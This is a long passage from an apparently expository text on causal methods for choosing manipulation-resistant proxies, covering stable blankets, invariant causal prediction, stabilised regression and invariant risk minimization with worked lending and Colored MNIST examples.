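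2. Among the direct effects of the target, $X_3$ and $X_4$, strike out any that the optimiser can reach, along with everything downstream of them. This removes $X_4$ and $X_5$, the "forbidden" variables.
3. Add the direct effects that remain, here $X_3$.
4. Add any other direct causes of those remaining effects. $X_3$ has none.

The stable blanket is therefore $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$. The optimiser can't manipulate $X_5$ directly, but the blanket excludes $X_5$ because faking $X_4$ can change it.

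The fourth step can add variables that are unrelated to the target, because they can help correct a variable that is related to it. Suppose the lender's record also depends on how light the instalments on the earlier loan were, so that $X_3 := Y + D + N_3$, where $D$ has variance 1 and is independent of everything else. A lender who knows $D$ can subtract it from $X_3$, which reduces the error from 0.67 to 0.5. If applicants can choose $D$, leaving it out also gives them a new way to game the formula, since an applicant could take a loan with very light instalments and build up a good record without becoming any better at repaying.

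The size of the blanket depends on which variables the optimiser can reach. If it can reach none, the blanket is the *Markov blanket*, the smallest set that holds all the information the other variables carry about the target. If it can reach every variable, the blanket contains only the target's parents.

Ordinary regression may not discard the bad variables, so it can't replace the graph. Pfister and colleagues show this in a model that matches the running example without $X_3$. If the average of $X_2$ shifts between environments with variance $V$, regression on the pooled data gives $X_2$ a coefficient of $1/(2+V)$. This is 0.5 without any shifts and still 0.33 when $V$ is 1. It approaches zero only as the shifts become very large, so a designer whose past data contain only mild gaming will keep relying on $X_2$.

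### When the blanket beats the parents

Under any given intervention, no formula that avoids the forbidden variables has a lower average error than the best formula based on the stable blanket, because the other permitted variables add no information about the target once the designer has the blanket. The optimiser can't change that. Pfister and colleagues had shown only that, among invariant sets, the blanket has the lowest error averaged across environments. The newer result of Kühne and colleagues holds in each environment separately, for yes-or-no targets as well as numerical ones.

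The parents are permitted variables, so the blanket is at least as good as the parents under the same intervention. But the optimiser might respond differently to the two formulas. Kühne and colleagues prove that the blanket still does at least as well for two kinds of goal:

- The optimiser wants to make the designer's error as large as possible.
- The optimiser wants to raise (or lower) the average prediction, and weighs this against a cost that doesn't depend on the formula.

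Applicants usually have the second goal. The proof uses the fact that, under every intervention, the average prediction of either formula equals the average of the target. In the running example, raising $X_1$ by one unit raises both $X_1$ and $(X_1+X_3)/2$ by one unit on average. The optimiser therefore has the same incentives under both formulas and makes the same choice. A lender who adds $X_3$ gets better predictions without weakening the incentive to improve.

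For other goals, using the parents can give the designer a lower error than using the blanket. In one example, the optimiser controls a switch, which is the target's only parent. The target is 1 with probability 1/2 when the switch is off and 1/3 when it is on. A second variable equals the target when the switch is on and is always 0 when it is off. The blanket contains both variables, so with the switch on it predicts the target perfectly, while the switch alone leaves an error of 2/9. With the switch off, both formulas have an error of 1/4. The optimiser wants the average *squared* prediction to be small. If the designer uses the switch alone, the optimiser turns the switch on, because that lowers the average squared prediction from 1/4 to 1/9. If the designer uses the blanket, turning the switch on would raise it from 1/4 to 1/3, so the optimiser leaves the switch off. The designer's error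 is then 1/4 instead of 2/9. The blanket is never less accurate under the same intervention, but here using it changes which intervention the optimiser chooses.

### The worst case, and a forbidden variable that helps

A designer who doesn't know the optimiser's goal can minimise the largest error over all the interventions the optimiser could make. The error in the game can't exceed that maximum, whatever the optimiser's goal is. If the optimiser can make strong interventions, the blanket is the best choice by this standard, even compared with formulas that use forbidden variables.

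Kühne and colleagues give two versions of this condition. Under the simpler one, the optimiser can replace every reachable direct effect of the target with pure noise, and any direct effect downstream of a reachable one is also reachable. For example, the effects of a patient's health might be several sensor readings and questionnaires, each of which the patient could falsify without altering the others. The more general version requires only that, for every intervention, there is another that leaves the distribution of the blanket variables unchanged and makes the forbidden variables useless. The optimiser need only come arbitrarily close to this, for instance by adding more and more noise to $X_2$.

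Many real optimisers are weaker. If applicants can inflate $X_2$ by at most 1, the formula with all three variables has a worst-case error of 0.44, lower than the blanket's 0.5. The choice therefore depends on how much people can fake. Kühne and colleagues leave the best strategy against such limited optimisers to future work.

The part of the condition about downstream effects also matters. Let $Y$ be the result of a fair coin toss, and let $S$ be a binary effect of $Y$ that the optimiser can manipulate. A meter $M$ shows $Y$ correctly when $S=0$, but when $S=1$ it shows the wrong value with probability $p$, which is below one half. The optimiser can't manipulate $M$ directly, but $M$ is downstream of $S$, so the condition forbids both variables. The blanket is then empty, and the designer can only predict 1/2 every time, with a squared error of 0.25.

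Yet the meter is informative whatever the optimiser does to $S$. Setting $S=1$ makes the meter less reliable, but the designer can see $S$ and adjust the prediction. The designer can trust the meter fully when $S=0$. When $S=1$, the designer can predict $1-p$ if the meter shows 1 and $p$ if it shows 0. With this rule, the error is never more than $p(1-p)$, or 0.09 when $p$ is 0.1.

For numerical targets, every graph that violates the downstream condition is compatible with some equations for which the blanket is not the best worst-case choice. But every graph is also compatible with equations for which the blanket is the best choice, such as those where the parents determine the target exactly. A designer therefore can't tell from the graph alone whether discarding the forbidden variables was a mistake.

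Preparing for the worst case can also be too cautious. Suppose $Y$ is standard normal and the designer has two readings, $A := Y + \delta + N_A$ and $B := \delta + N_B$, with the same shift $\delta$. The formula $(A-B)/3$ cancels the shift and has an error of 2/3, while predicting from the blanket, which is empty, gives an error of 1. If the optimiser can replace $A$ with noise and $\delta$ is $-1$, the error of $(A-B)/3$ can reach 4/3, so the worst-case standard favours the blanket. But an optimiser who wants *low* predictions wouldn't replace $A$, because that would raise the average prediction from 0 to 1/3, so $(A-B)/3$ is the better choice against that optimiser.

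### When the graph changes after deployment

The designer draws the graph before publishing the formula, and the optimiser may then add arrows to it. In the five-variable graph, for example, people might start to choose $X_4$ in light of $X_1$ and $X_3$. Kühne and colleagues prove that the old graph still gives the right blanket if the new arrows create no loop and none of them runs from the target or a forbidden variable into a manipulated variable. The manipulated variables may keep the inputs they already had.

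Both conditions are mostly about timing. They are realistic when someone fills in a whole application before submitting it, but less so when people can change one answer after seeing how the system reacted to another. They also fail if people start basing their choices on the target itself. In the instalment example, applicants who know they are poor at repaying might begin to choose light instalments for that reason. $D$ then becomes a reachable effect of the target and $X_3$ lies downstream of it, so both are forbidden and only $X_1$ remains. If the lender kept using the old blanket, applicants could change the accuracy of its formula.

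### When some variables are hidden

The procedure assumes that the designer records every relevant variable. In *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles*, Xiang (2026) extends it to graphs with hidden variables and finds that an invariant set may not exist. The lender who doesn't record family wealth has no invariant set if applicants can change their income. Using income alone fails because family wealth confounds income and repayment, and using no variables fails because average repayment changes with income.

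There can also be several candidate sets. In one of Kühne and colleagues' examples, two sets are invariant and neither contains the other. Their errors are 0.2 and 0.75 when one arrow in the graph has a coefficient of 2, but 0.8 and 0.75 when the coefficient is 0.5. The better set therefore depends on the coefficient, which can't be read from the graph.

In *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2018) describe a method for some graphs where no useful set of variables is invariant. For example, a hospital might want to diagnose lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Aspirin relieves the pain, and doctors also prescribe it to smokers, but the records don't include smoking. How much aspirin use reveals about smoking, and so about cancer, depends on each hospital's prescribing habits. The relationship between chest pain and cancer also depends on those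 habits, because aspirin affects pain. The method, called "graph surgery", calculates how likely cancer would be, given the patient's pain, if aspirin had been assigned without regard to smoking. This requires only the overall rate of cancer and the effect of cancer and aspirin on pain. In simulations, the formula stayed accurate however much prescribing habits changed, although ordinary regression did better when they changed only a little.

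When several surgical formulas are available, the method selects the one with the lowest error on past data. Kühne and colleagues construct a case where the selected formula has an error of 1/4 in training but 3/4 after one intervention, while the blanket's error is always 2/3.

Choosing variables is harder still when the designer sees all the causes and effects only through imperfect records. Mazaheri, Mastakouri and colleagues, in *Causal Information Splitting*, point out that no perfectly invariant set exists in that case, so they try to reduce the environment's influence instead of removing it. A record of a hidden cause usually helps, even though its link to the target is unstable. A record of a hidden effect that shifts between environments does harm, and some records reflect both a hidden cause and such an effect.

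### Simulated optimisers

Kühne and colleagues simulated the game on their five-variable graph. The optimiser was a neural network that could shift $X_1$ and $X_4$ by up to a fixed bound, and they trained it either to maximise the designer's error or to minimise the average prediction. In the version with linear equations, the designer had the exact best formula for each set. Those equations imply that, when nobody intervenes, the squared error is 0.16 for the parents, 0.083 for the blanket and 0.016 for all five variables, so the full set's error is about a fifth of the blanket's. But shifting everyone's $X_4$ by about 0.45, a seventh of its standard deviation, is enough to make the full set less accurate than the blanket. In the simulations, the errors of the parents and the blanket stayed constant as the bound grew, while the error of the full set rose sharply.

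In a second version with curved relationships, the designer had to learn each formula from 50,000 observations. The ranking was the same, but the errors of the parents and the blanket now rose slightly as the optimiser became stronger. For the parents, the whole rise between bounds of 0.25 and 1 came from estimation error. The true relationship had not changed, but the optimiser had pushed people towards values where the fitted formula was wrong. This is the extremal problem, which invariance doesn't solve. For the blanket, about 80% of the rise occurred because the optimiser lowered $X_1$ for most people, which moved the target into a range where $X_3$ is less informative about it.

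More training data flattened the curves for the parents and the blanket, but didn't stabilise the full set. Letting $X_4$ respond to $X_1$ and $X_3$ didn't change the ranking.

### A test in a light tunnel

Kühne and colleagues also played the game on a physical device, a tunnel with a coloured light at one end and sensors along its length. The tunnel is one of the small computer-controlled laboratories described in *The Causal Chambers* (2024), whose physics is well understood. In an earlier experiment with the tunnel, researchers used invariance to predict correctly that some models would lose accuracy. *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (2026) also uses the tunnel, with two training environments and one test environment, whereas Kühne and colleagues let an optimiser pick the test environment after the designer had trained a predictor.

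The target was whether the first infrared sensor read above 12,500. The designer could use the red, green and blue settings of the light, and an infrared and a visible-light sensor at each of two positions further along. The optimiser could affect only the last pair of sensors, by changing a small lamp above them and the angle of a polarising filter. In the three training environments, with 10,000 observations each, these changes either were absent or made the last infrared sensor a good predictor of the target. The optimiser chose among 49 candidate environments, including some that reversed this pattern, to minimise the average prediction.

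Only the predictor that used every variable gave the optimiser much influence over the average prediction, and it had the largest error when the optimiser had many environments to choose from. Predictors that left out the last pair of sensors kept nearly the same error throughout. However, the test was fairly mild, because even at the largest budget reported, the optimiser could choose only among the 24 environments closest to a reference setting, and these did not include the strongest reversals.

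The experiment also showed how a designer can get the graph wrong. The tunnel's documentation lists the known causal arrows, and if a designer treats that list as complete, the stable blanket contains only the three colour settings. That graph implies that the sensors at the first two positions are independent given the colour settings, but statistical tests rejected this in most training environments. Kühne and colleagues suspect a hidden common cause, such as background light. When this cause is added to the graph, the most informative invariant set also includes the middle pair of sensors, and using them reduced the error.

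The mistake led only to some loss of accuracy, because the colour settings are an invariant set under either graph. Overlooking a variable that the optimiser can affect would have been more dangerous. Stabilised classification, which searches for invariant and predictive sets without a graph, selected the colour settings and the middle pair of sensors from the training data alone.

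## Testing candidate proxies across environments with invariant causal prediction

A designer who has no causal graph, or doesn't trust the one available, can look for invariant sets directly in the data. This requires records from at least two environments, such as two regions, or the years before and after a change in the market. Invariant causal prediction (ICP), the procedure that Peters and colleagues introduced, has three steps:

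1. Take every set of candidate variables, including the empty set, and test whether the target has the same distribution given those variables in every environment.
2. Discard the sets that fail the test.
3. Return the variables that appear in all the remaining sets.

Suppose the lender in the running example has recorded income $X_1$, the credit file $X_2$ and repayment $Y$ in two regions, but doesn't know which causes which. In region 1, all the noise terms have variance 1. In region 2, incomes are more spread out and credit files are less reliable, so $X_1$ and the noise in $X_2$ both have variance 4. The table gives the best formula for each set, with its mean squared error.

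| Set | Formula in region 1 | Error | Formula in region 2 | Error | Invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 | No |
| $X_1$ | $X_1$ | 1 | $X_1$ | 1 | Yes |
| $X_2$ | $0.67X_2$ | 0.67 | $0.56X_2$ | 2.22 | No |
| $X_1, X_2$ | $0.5X_1+0.5X_2$ | 0.5 | $0.8X_1+0.2X_2$ | 0.8 | No |

Only $X_1$ passes, so ICP returns $X_1$. The lender didn't have to know the direction of any arrow, or even which variables had changed between the regions.

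Formulas estimated from real samples always differ a little, so the test has to determine whether they differ by more than chance. Peters and colleagues give two ways to do this. The first fits a regression to all environments but one, uses it to predict the one left out, and checks whether the errors are larger than expected. The second, which is faster, fits one regression to the pooled data and compares the mean and variance of its errors across environments. In the example, the pooled formula for $X_1$ and $X_2$ has an error of 0.59 in region 1 and 0.84 in region 2. With 100 applicants per region, the faster test would often miss that gap, but directly comparing the weights on $X_2$, 0.5 and 0.2, would almost always reveal the difference.

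### What ICP guarantees, and on what assumptions

Write $S^*$ for the parents of the target and $\hat S$ for the set that ICP returns. If the test rejects a truly invariant set with probability at most $\alpha$, then

$$P(\hat S \subseteq S^*) \geq 1-\alpha.$$

Because the parents form an invariant set, they pass the test with probability at least $1-\alpha$. ICP returns only the variables shared by every set that passes, so when the parents pass, every variable it returns is a parent. This guarantee depends only on the test of the parents, so the designer doesn't need to correct for testing thousands of sets. It also holds for any collection of environments, though ICP returns few variables or none if the environments are uninformative.

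Peters and colleagues checked this on 100 simulated linear systems, with 1,000 datasets from each. ICP kept its rate of false selections within the intended 5%, while every other method they tried reached 40% or more in some systems. ICP was less often the best method for finding exactly the right set, leading in 23 of the 100 systems compared with 54 for LiNGAM, which relies on the noise not being normally distributed.

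The guarantee requires the parents to be invariant, and they won't be if some environment changes the target's own equation. For example, a lender that treats calendar years as environments may include a recession year, when people at every income level repay less. If the designer thinks this happened in only a few environments, Peters and colleagues suggest accepting any set of predictors that is invariant after leaving out some group of that many environments.

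Hidden confounding can also make the parents fail the invariance test. In the earlier case of unrecorded family wealth $U$, with $X_1 := U + N_1$ and $Y := X_1 + U + N_Y$, if the variance of $N_1$ rises from 1 to 4 between regions, the slope of $Y$ on $X_1$ falls from 1.5 to 1.2 and the variance of $Y$ rises from 6 to 9. Both $X_1$ and the empty set therefore fail, and ICP returns nothing.

Peters and colleagues describe another test for cases where the hidden variable has the same distribution in every environment. The designer looks for a coefficient $\gamma$ such that $Y-\gamma X_1$ also has the same distribution in every environment. Here only $\gamma = 1$, the true effect of income, works. Ordinary regression doesn't find this value, so the designer may have to try many values for each coefficient, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables.

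The test also has to allow for the right kind of relationship. Peters and colleagues argue that a wrong model usually does limited harm, because either every set fails or, under some conditions, ICP returns only variables upstream of the target. But Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, construct a case where a linear test leads ICP to return an effect. The average of $X_1$ shifts between environments, and

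$$Y := X_1 + 0.5X_1^2 + N_Y, \qquad X_2 := Y - X_1 + 0.5X_1^2 + N_2,$$

where all the noise terms are normal with the same variance. The cause $X_1$ fails on its own, because a straight line fits a different part of the curve in each environment. The formula $X_1 + 0.5X_2$ passes, since its error is always $0.5(N_Y - N_2)$. With enough data, linear ICP therefore returns both variables, and an optimiser who inflates $X_2$ by $b$ raises the formula by $b/2$ for nothing. The equations have to match very precisely for this to happen, so it may be rare in practice.

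ICP can return nothing for different reasons, so the designer should check which sets passed. If the empty set passed, the target's distribution didn't detectably change between environments, and more varied environments might help. If every set failed, one of the assumptions is probably wrong, and more data of the same kind won't fix it. In their analysis of yeast genes, Peters and colleagues made no prediction for a gene unless at least one set passed with a p-value above 0.1.

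### Taking the intersection or the most predictive set

ICP is meant to find causes, but a designer who mainly wants an accurate proxy might prefer the invariant set that predicts the target best. Kühne and colleagues propose this rule as one option when the graph is unknown. If the environments are informative enough, it finds the stable blanket or a set that predicts equally well. The table shows what each rule selects in the two-region example, depending on which variances differ between the regions.

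| What differs between regions | Sets that pass | ICP returns | Most predictive invariant set |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ and the noise in $X_2$ | $\{X_1\}$ | $X_1$ | $X_1$ |
| Only the noise in $X_2$ | Empty, $\{X_1\}$ | Nothing | $X_1$ |
| Only $X_1$ | $\{X_1\}$, $\{X_1,X_2\}$ | $X_1$ | $X_1, X_2$ |
| Neither | All four | Nothing | $X_1, X_2$ |

In the second row, repayment has the same distribution in both regions, so the empty set passes the invariance test and ICP selects no variables. The most predictive rule does better because it still selects income.

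The third row is more worrying. The noise in the credit file is the same in both regions, so $(X_1+X_2)/2$ predicts equally well in each and the pair passes. ICP still returns only $X_1$, the one variable that the two passing sets share. The rule that picks the most predictive passing set chooses the pair, which has half the error, and applicants can then game the formula by inflating $X_2$.

A set that passes only because the data were uninformative can remove variables from ICP's answer but can't add any. A rule that chooses the most predictive passing set may select it, however, because effects that people can fake are often good predictors in ordinary data.

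ICP can omit a cause, which leaves the proxy open to manipulation. In the nail factory, the value of the output was $Y := X_1 + 2V + N_Y$, where $X_1$ was the number of nails and $V$ their size. Suppose only the number varied between environments, independently of size. Both $\{X_1\}$ and $\{X_1,V\}$ pass, so ICP returns only the number. The number is a real cause, as guaranteed, but the factory can still raise it by making smaller nails. Choosing the most predictive set that passes is safer here, because that set includes size.

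ICP also leaves out effects that nobody can fake. Adding the lender's own repayment record $X_3$ to income would halve the error, but $X_3$ isn't a parent, so ICP returns it only by mistake, no matter how many environments the lender has.

A designer who knows which variables people can change could combine the two rules by first excluding every changeable variable that ICP hasn't identified as a cause, then choosing the most predictive invariant set from the rest. In the third row, with $X_3$ added, this gives $X_1$ and $X_3$. The combination still has weaknesses, since it would drop nail size in the factory example and could keep a variable downstream of a fakeable effect if that effect never varied in the data.

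*Stabilised regression*, the method of Pfister and colleagues, is a more cautious version of the most predictive rule. It fits a regression for each set, scores it for stability across environments and for accuracy, and averages the predictions of all the sets that do well enough on both. It sets the accuracy cutoff by repeatedly resampling the data to measure how much the score of the best stable set varies by chance. Averaging reduces the damage when a single bad set passes by luck, but it doesn't help in the third row of the table, where $\{X_1\}$ is too inaccurate to be included and only the gameable pair remains.

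Pfister and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 simulated systems, with shifts of up to 1 in the training environments and up to 10 in the test environments. In the 458 systems where some predictors were unstable, it had lower errors than ordinary regression and the other methods they compared. The test shifts affected the same variables as the training shifts, so the simulation doesn't cover an optimiser who starts to manipulate a variable that was stable throughout training.

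### When a set passes because the test is weak

A test may fail to reject a set because the set is invariant, or because there are too few data to show that it isn't. Suppose the noise in $X_2$ rises from 1 to 1.2 between regions, so the weight on $X_2$ falls from 0.5 to about 0.45. With 100 applicants per region, a comparison of the weights at the 5% level detects this change about 10% of the time. The lender would need about 1,900 applicants per region to detect it 80% of the time.

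Wrongly accepting the pair doesn't affect ICP's guarantee, because it can't add $X_2$ to ICP's answer. But a rule that picks the most predictive accepted set would usually select the pair and leave the lender open to gaming. A designer who uses that rule can require a higher p-value to accept a set, but this also rejects more of the truly invariant sets.

The tests become weaker still when the relationships are curved. Heinze-Deml and colleagues compare six kinds of test that allow for this, each of which misses some kinds of change. One checks whether knowing the environment improves predictions of the target, but it misses any change that affects only the amount of noise. Another fits a single curve to the pooled data and compares the errors across environments. It was the most reliable in their simulations, but it can miss a change in slope. For example, if $Y$ rises by 2 per unit of $X$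 in one environment and falls by 1 in the other, the pooled line has a slope of 0.5. When $X$ is symmetric around zero and the noise is the same, the errors then have the same distribution in both environments. The designer can guard against this by checking whether the errors are correlated with $X$ within each environment.

In those simulations, false selections stayed at or below about 5%, but the tests often missed real causes. Heinze-Deml and colleagues scored each result by dividing the number of variables in both the returned set and the true set by the number in either, so that 1 is a perfect score. The average was about 0.4, which overstates how well the tests found causes, because two of the six targets had none and returning nothing for them counted as perfect. For a target with three causes, the best scores were around 0.1.

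They also applied the method to national fertility rates, with nine candidate causes and six continents as environments. The sets that passed had no variable in common. One contained only under-five mortality, while the others contained infant mortality and various economic measures. ICP therefore returned no variables, even though the empty set had failed the test.

To learn more from such results, Heinze-Deml and colleagues look for a *defining set*, a smallest possible group of variables that includes at least one member of every passing set. Infant and under-five mortality form a defining set here, so at least one of them is a cause, with 90% confidence if the assumptions hold. A designer could use both in a proxy, but if an optimiser can move one without the other, the designer can't tell from the data which is safe.

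The fertility models predicted well on new continents. Heinze-Deml and colleagues left out one continent at a time and predicted how fertility had changed in its countries between 1973 and 2008. Intervals meant to contain the true change 80% of the time did so for 88% of countries. Intervals from a random forest, a standard machine learning method, did so for only 61% when it used all nine variables. Nobody was trying to manipulate the predictions, so this is evidence about natural shifts only.

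Better tests can't remove the difficulty entirely. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that no test can work for every possible relationship when the conditioning variable is continuous, as income is. At any sample size, a test that wrongly rejects invariant sets at most 5% of the time, whatever the relationship, also rejects non-invariant sets at most 5% of the time. No two applicants have exactly the same income, and a sufficiently jagged relationship that is identical in both regions can produce data that look as if the regions differ. If income came in just two bands, the lender could avoid the problem by comparing the regions within each band. With continuous income, ICP's guarantee depends on an assumption about how simple the relationship is.

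Shah and Peters offer a test that makes this assumption easier to judge. It predicts both the target and the environment from the candidate variables, then checks whether the two sets of errors are correlated. The test is valid as long as both predictions are reasonably accurate. However, it would pass all four sets in the two-region example. It would pass the pair because the best formulas for the two regions differ by $0.3(X_1-X_2)$, which is positive for some applicants, negative for others, and zero on average. ICP would then return no variables, and the rule of choosing the most predictive set that passes would select the gameable pair.

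### The cost of searching every set

With $d$ candidate variables there are $2^d$ sets to test. Ten variables give 1,024 sets and thirty give more than a billion. Pfister and colleagues put the practical limit for a full search at about 15 variables.

ICP can stop early if the empty set passes, or if the sets that have passed so far share no variable, because the answer must then be empty. Otherwise, it has to test every set. To shorten the search, Peters and colleagues suggest limiting the size of the sets or first using ordinary regression methods to pick a few promising variables. For each of 6,170 yeast genes, they selected ten possible causes and tested sets of up to three, which left only 176 sets per gene. If the selection step keeps all the true causes with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the final guarantee weakens from $1-\alpha$ to $1-2\alpha$.

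Stabilised regression can also use a random sample of the sets, and Pfister and colleagues found that about 1,000 were often enough. These shortcuts all assume that the causes are among the recorded variables. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) note in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that finding causes is much harder with images or similar raw data, where no single recorded variable corresponds to a cause.

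### Choosing and creating environments

A designer who has only one dataset can divide it into environments, provided the dividing variable isn't affected by the target. A lender could split applicants by region or by date of application. It shouldn't split them by whether they later fell behind on payments, because that sorts people partly by the target, and even the true parents would fail the test. Finer splits may reveal more differences between environments but leave fewer observations in each. Peters and colleagues show that ICP's guarantee still holds if the designer merges environments, although ICP may find fewer causes.

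Experiments can be more informative than splits. Peters and colleagues prove that, for linear systems with normal noise and unlimited data, ICP can identify all the target's parents if there is a separate experiment on each variable other than the target. One experiment may be enough if it changes a parent that all the other parents influence directly.

The size of the change also matters. Suppose $B := -A + N_B$ and $Y := A + B + N_Y$, so that $A$ affects $Y$ directly and has an equal and opposite effect through $B$. If all the noise terms have the same variance, fixing either $A$ or $B$ at zero, its usual average, leaves the distribution of $Y$ unchanged. The empty set then passes and ICP returns nothing, although both variables are causes. Fixing them at values far from zero would avoid this.

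Changing different variables in different environments may also help. In simulations by Heinze-Deml and colleagues, changing every variable except the target didn't give ICP the most power. They suggest that the environments became too similar because the same variables had changed in each.

When experiments are expensive, the designer can use the results so far to choose the next one. Gamella and Heinze-Deml (2020), in *Active Invariant Causal Prediction*, start from the fact that if an experiment directly changes a parent, every invariant set must contain that parent (setting aside unlikely coincidences). ICP will then return it, given enough data. Their method therefore tries to pick experiments on parents, using three ways to narrow down the candidates:

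- Consider only variables that help predict the target when all the others are in the regression.
- After each experiment, compare the target's distribution with its distribution before any experiment. If it hasn't changed, the variable isn't upstream of the target and needs no further experiments.
- Skip, for the current round, any variable that appears in fewer than half of the sets that have passed. Every variable upstream of the target appears in at least half of the invariant sets, but the skip is only temporary because the tests make mistakes.

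The method then chooses at random among the remaining variables. In simulations, this usually found the parents faster than choosing experiments entirely at random. Each round needs fewer tests, because a set that has failed once can't become invariant when new environments are added. But the designer has to correct for repeated testing. To keep the overall error rate at 5% over ten rounds, the designer has to test at the 0.5% level in each round, which makes bad sets harder to reject.

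This way of choosing experiments suits ICP better than it suits a designer who also wants to use effects. Suppose the lender has income $X_1$, the credit file $X_2$ and its own record $X_3$, and an experiment has changed only income. ICP has already found the one parent, so an experiment on $X_2$ can't improve its answer. But a designer looking for the most predictive rule needs that experiment, because until something changes the credit file independently of repayment, the data can't distinguish $X_2$, which applicants can pad, from $X_3$, which they can't.

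## Learning an invariant proxy from raw data with invariant risk minimization

ICP needs a list of variables that could be causes, and a designer who wants to score photographs or written answers has no such list. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) points out that the causal relationships are between the objects photographed, not between pixels.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" uses the example of a neural network that learns to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in its training photographs stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so the network can do well by looking at the background, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. If the photographs come from two countries, 80% of the cows might have a green background in one and 90% in the other. The link between cows and green then differs between the countries, while a cow has the same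 shape in both. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) uses differences like this to learn which features to keep.

### The objective and its practical version

IRM splits the predictor in two. A *representation* $\Phi$ turns the raw input into features, and a *classifier* $w$ turns the features into a prediction. If $R^e$ is the average error in environment $e$, the objective is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi),$$

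under the constraint that no other classifier $v$ has a lower error with the same features in any environment. In symbols, $R^e(v\circ\Phi)\geq R^e(w\circ\Phi)$ for every $v$ and every $e$.

Minimizing the sum alone is empirical risk minimization (ERM), the ordinary way of training. The constraint requires $w$ to be the best possible classifier for those features in each environment separately. Greenness fails this test because the best classifier would give it more weight in the second country than in the first. For the usual measures of error, the constraint means that the average of the target given the features is the same in every environment.

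ICP is stricter than IRM because it requires the whole distribution of $Y$ given the chosen variables to stay the same across environments. This matters when the amount of noise in $Y$ varies. In Arjovsky and colleagues' version of the running example, $X_1$ is a cause of $Y$ and $X_2$ is an effect, and both $X_1$ and the noise in $Y$ have a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. With enough data, ICP rejects every set of variables, including $X_1$ alone, because $Y$ is more spread out around $X_1$ in the second environment. IRM can still use $X_1$ because its best coefficient is 1 in both environments.

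The objective is hard to optimise because it has two levels. Checking the constraint for a single representation means finding the best classifier in every environment, and training changes the representation thousands of times. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore propose a practical version, IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_e \Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big]$$

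- $\Phi$ is now the whole predictor, and its output is the score.
- $w$ is a single number that multiplies the score. It stays fixed at 1, because $\Phi$ can absorb any other value.
- The gradient measures how quickly the error in environment $e$ would change if someone scaled every score slightly up or down. It is zero when no rescaling would help.
- $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. At zero, IRMv1 is the same as ERM.

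The gradient is easier to minimise than a more obvious penalty, the distance between $w$ and the best classifier in each environment, because the gradient doesn't jump when the representation drops a feature completely. The distance does jump, because as long as the feature has even a tiny weight, the best classifier can recover it by multiplying it by a huge number.

If error means half the squared error, the gradient is $E[\Phi^2]-E[\Phi Y]$. Take the two regions from the discussion of ICP, where incomes are more spread out and credit files less reliable in region 2. For the score $(X_1+X_2)/2$, both averages are 1.5 in region 1, so the gradient is zero. In region 2 they are 5.25 and 4.5. The scores there are too extreme, and multiplying them by 0.86 would reduce the error, so IRMv1 penalizes this score. The score $X_1$ has a gradient of zero in both regions. The only other linear combination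 of $X_1$ and $X_2$ with this property is the score that is always zero. With a large enough $\lambda$, IRMv1 therefore gives the same answer as ICP here, without testing any sets.

### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on *Colored MNIST*, an image dataset they made from a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network classifies each digit as below five or not, but a random 25% of the labels are wrong. Each digit is red or green, and the colour disagrees with the label in 10% of cases in one training environment and 20% in the other. Colour is therefore a better guide to the label than shape in training. In the test environment, colour disagrees with the label in 90% of cases.

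An ERM network was right 87.4% of the time in training and 17.1% in the test. IRMv1 scored 70.8% and 66.9%, close to the 73% of a network given only grey digits. The best possible score from shape alone is 75%. However, the comparison is biased towards IRMv1 because Arjovsky and colleagues chose its settings partly by its accuracy in the test environment, which a designer can't do when that environment doesn't exist yet.

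Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduce the problem to two bits so that they can solve it exactly. The target $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The shape $X_1$ and the colour $X_2$ each equal $Y$, or $-Y$ when they are wrong. Shape is wrong equally often in every environment, while colour's error rate varies. For a designer, colour is like a variable that people can easily fake.

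In the favourable case, which matches the original experiment, shape is wrong 25% of the time, and colour is wrong 10% of the time in one training environment and 20% in the other. ERM mostly follows colour. IRM and its linear form (IRMv1 with the penalty as a strict requirement) both give the score $0.5X_1$, which ignores colour. Kamath and colleagues measure loss as half the mean squared error. In training, the loss is about 0.22 for ERM and 0.375 for IRM. When colour is wrong 90% of the time, ERM's loss rises to 0.985, while IRM's stays at 0.375. Always answering zero would give a loss of 0.5.

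In the unfavourable case, shape is wrong only 10% of the time, and colour is wrong 20% and 25%. Shape is now the better guide in both training environments, so the problem looks easier. The losses are:

| Colour wrong | ERM | True IRM | Linear form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (training) | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 25% (training) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 90% (flipped) | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

The linear form does worse than ordinary training when colour flips. All three predictors choose between $+1$ and $-1$ according to shape, so their accuracy is identical and the damage appears only in the size of the scores. That still matters if people compete for a higher score. Switching to the favoured colour without changing shape raises the score by 0.49 under ERM and by 0.66 under the linear form, so the penalty meant to discourage gaming increases the reward for it.

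### Why the linear form admits predictors that are not invariant

True invariance requires the average target at each score to be the same across environments. The linear form checks only whether rescaling all the scores by the same factor would reduce the loss, so errors at different scores can cancel out. The table shows what happens for images whose shape indicates $+1$.

| Colour indicates | Linear form's score | Average target, colour wrong 20% | Colour wrong 25% | Colour wrong 90% |
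|---|---|---|---|---|
| $+1$ | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0 |
| $-1$ | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

When colour flips, examples scored 0.96 have an average target of 0, and those scored 0.29 have an average target of 0.98. These large errors are in opposite directions and cancel exactly, so the gradient is zero and the predictor passes.

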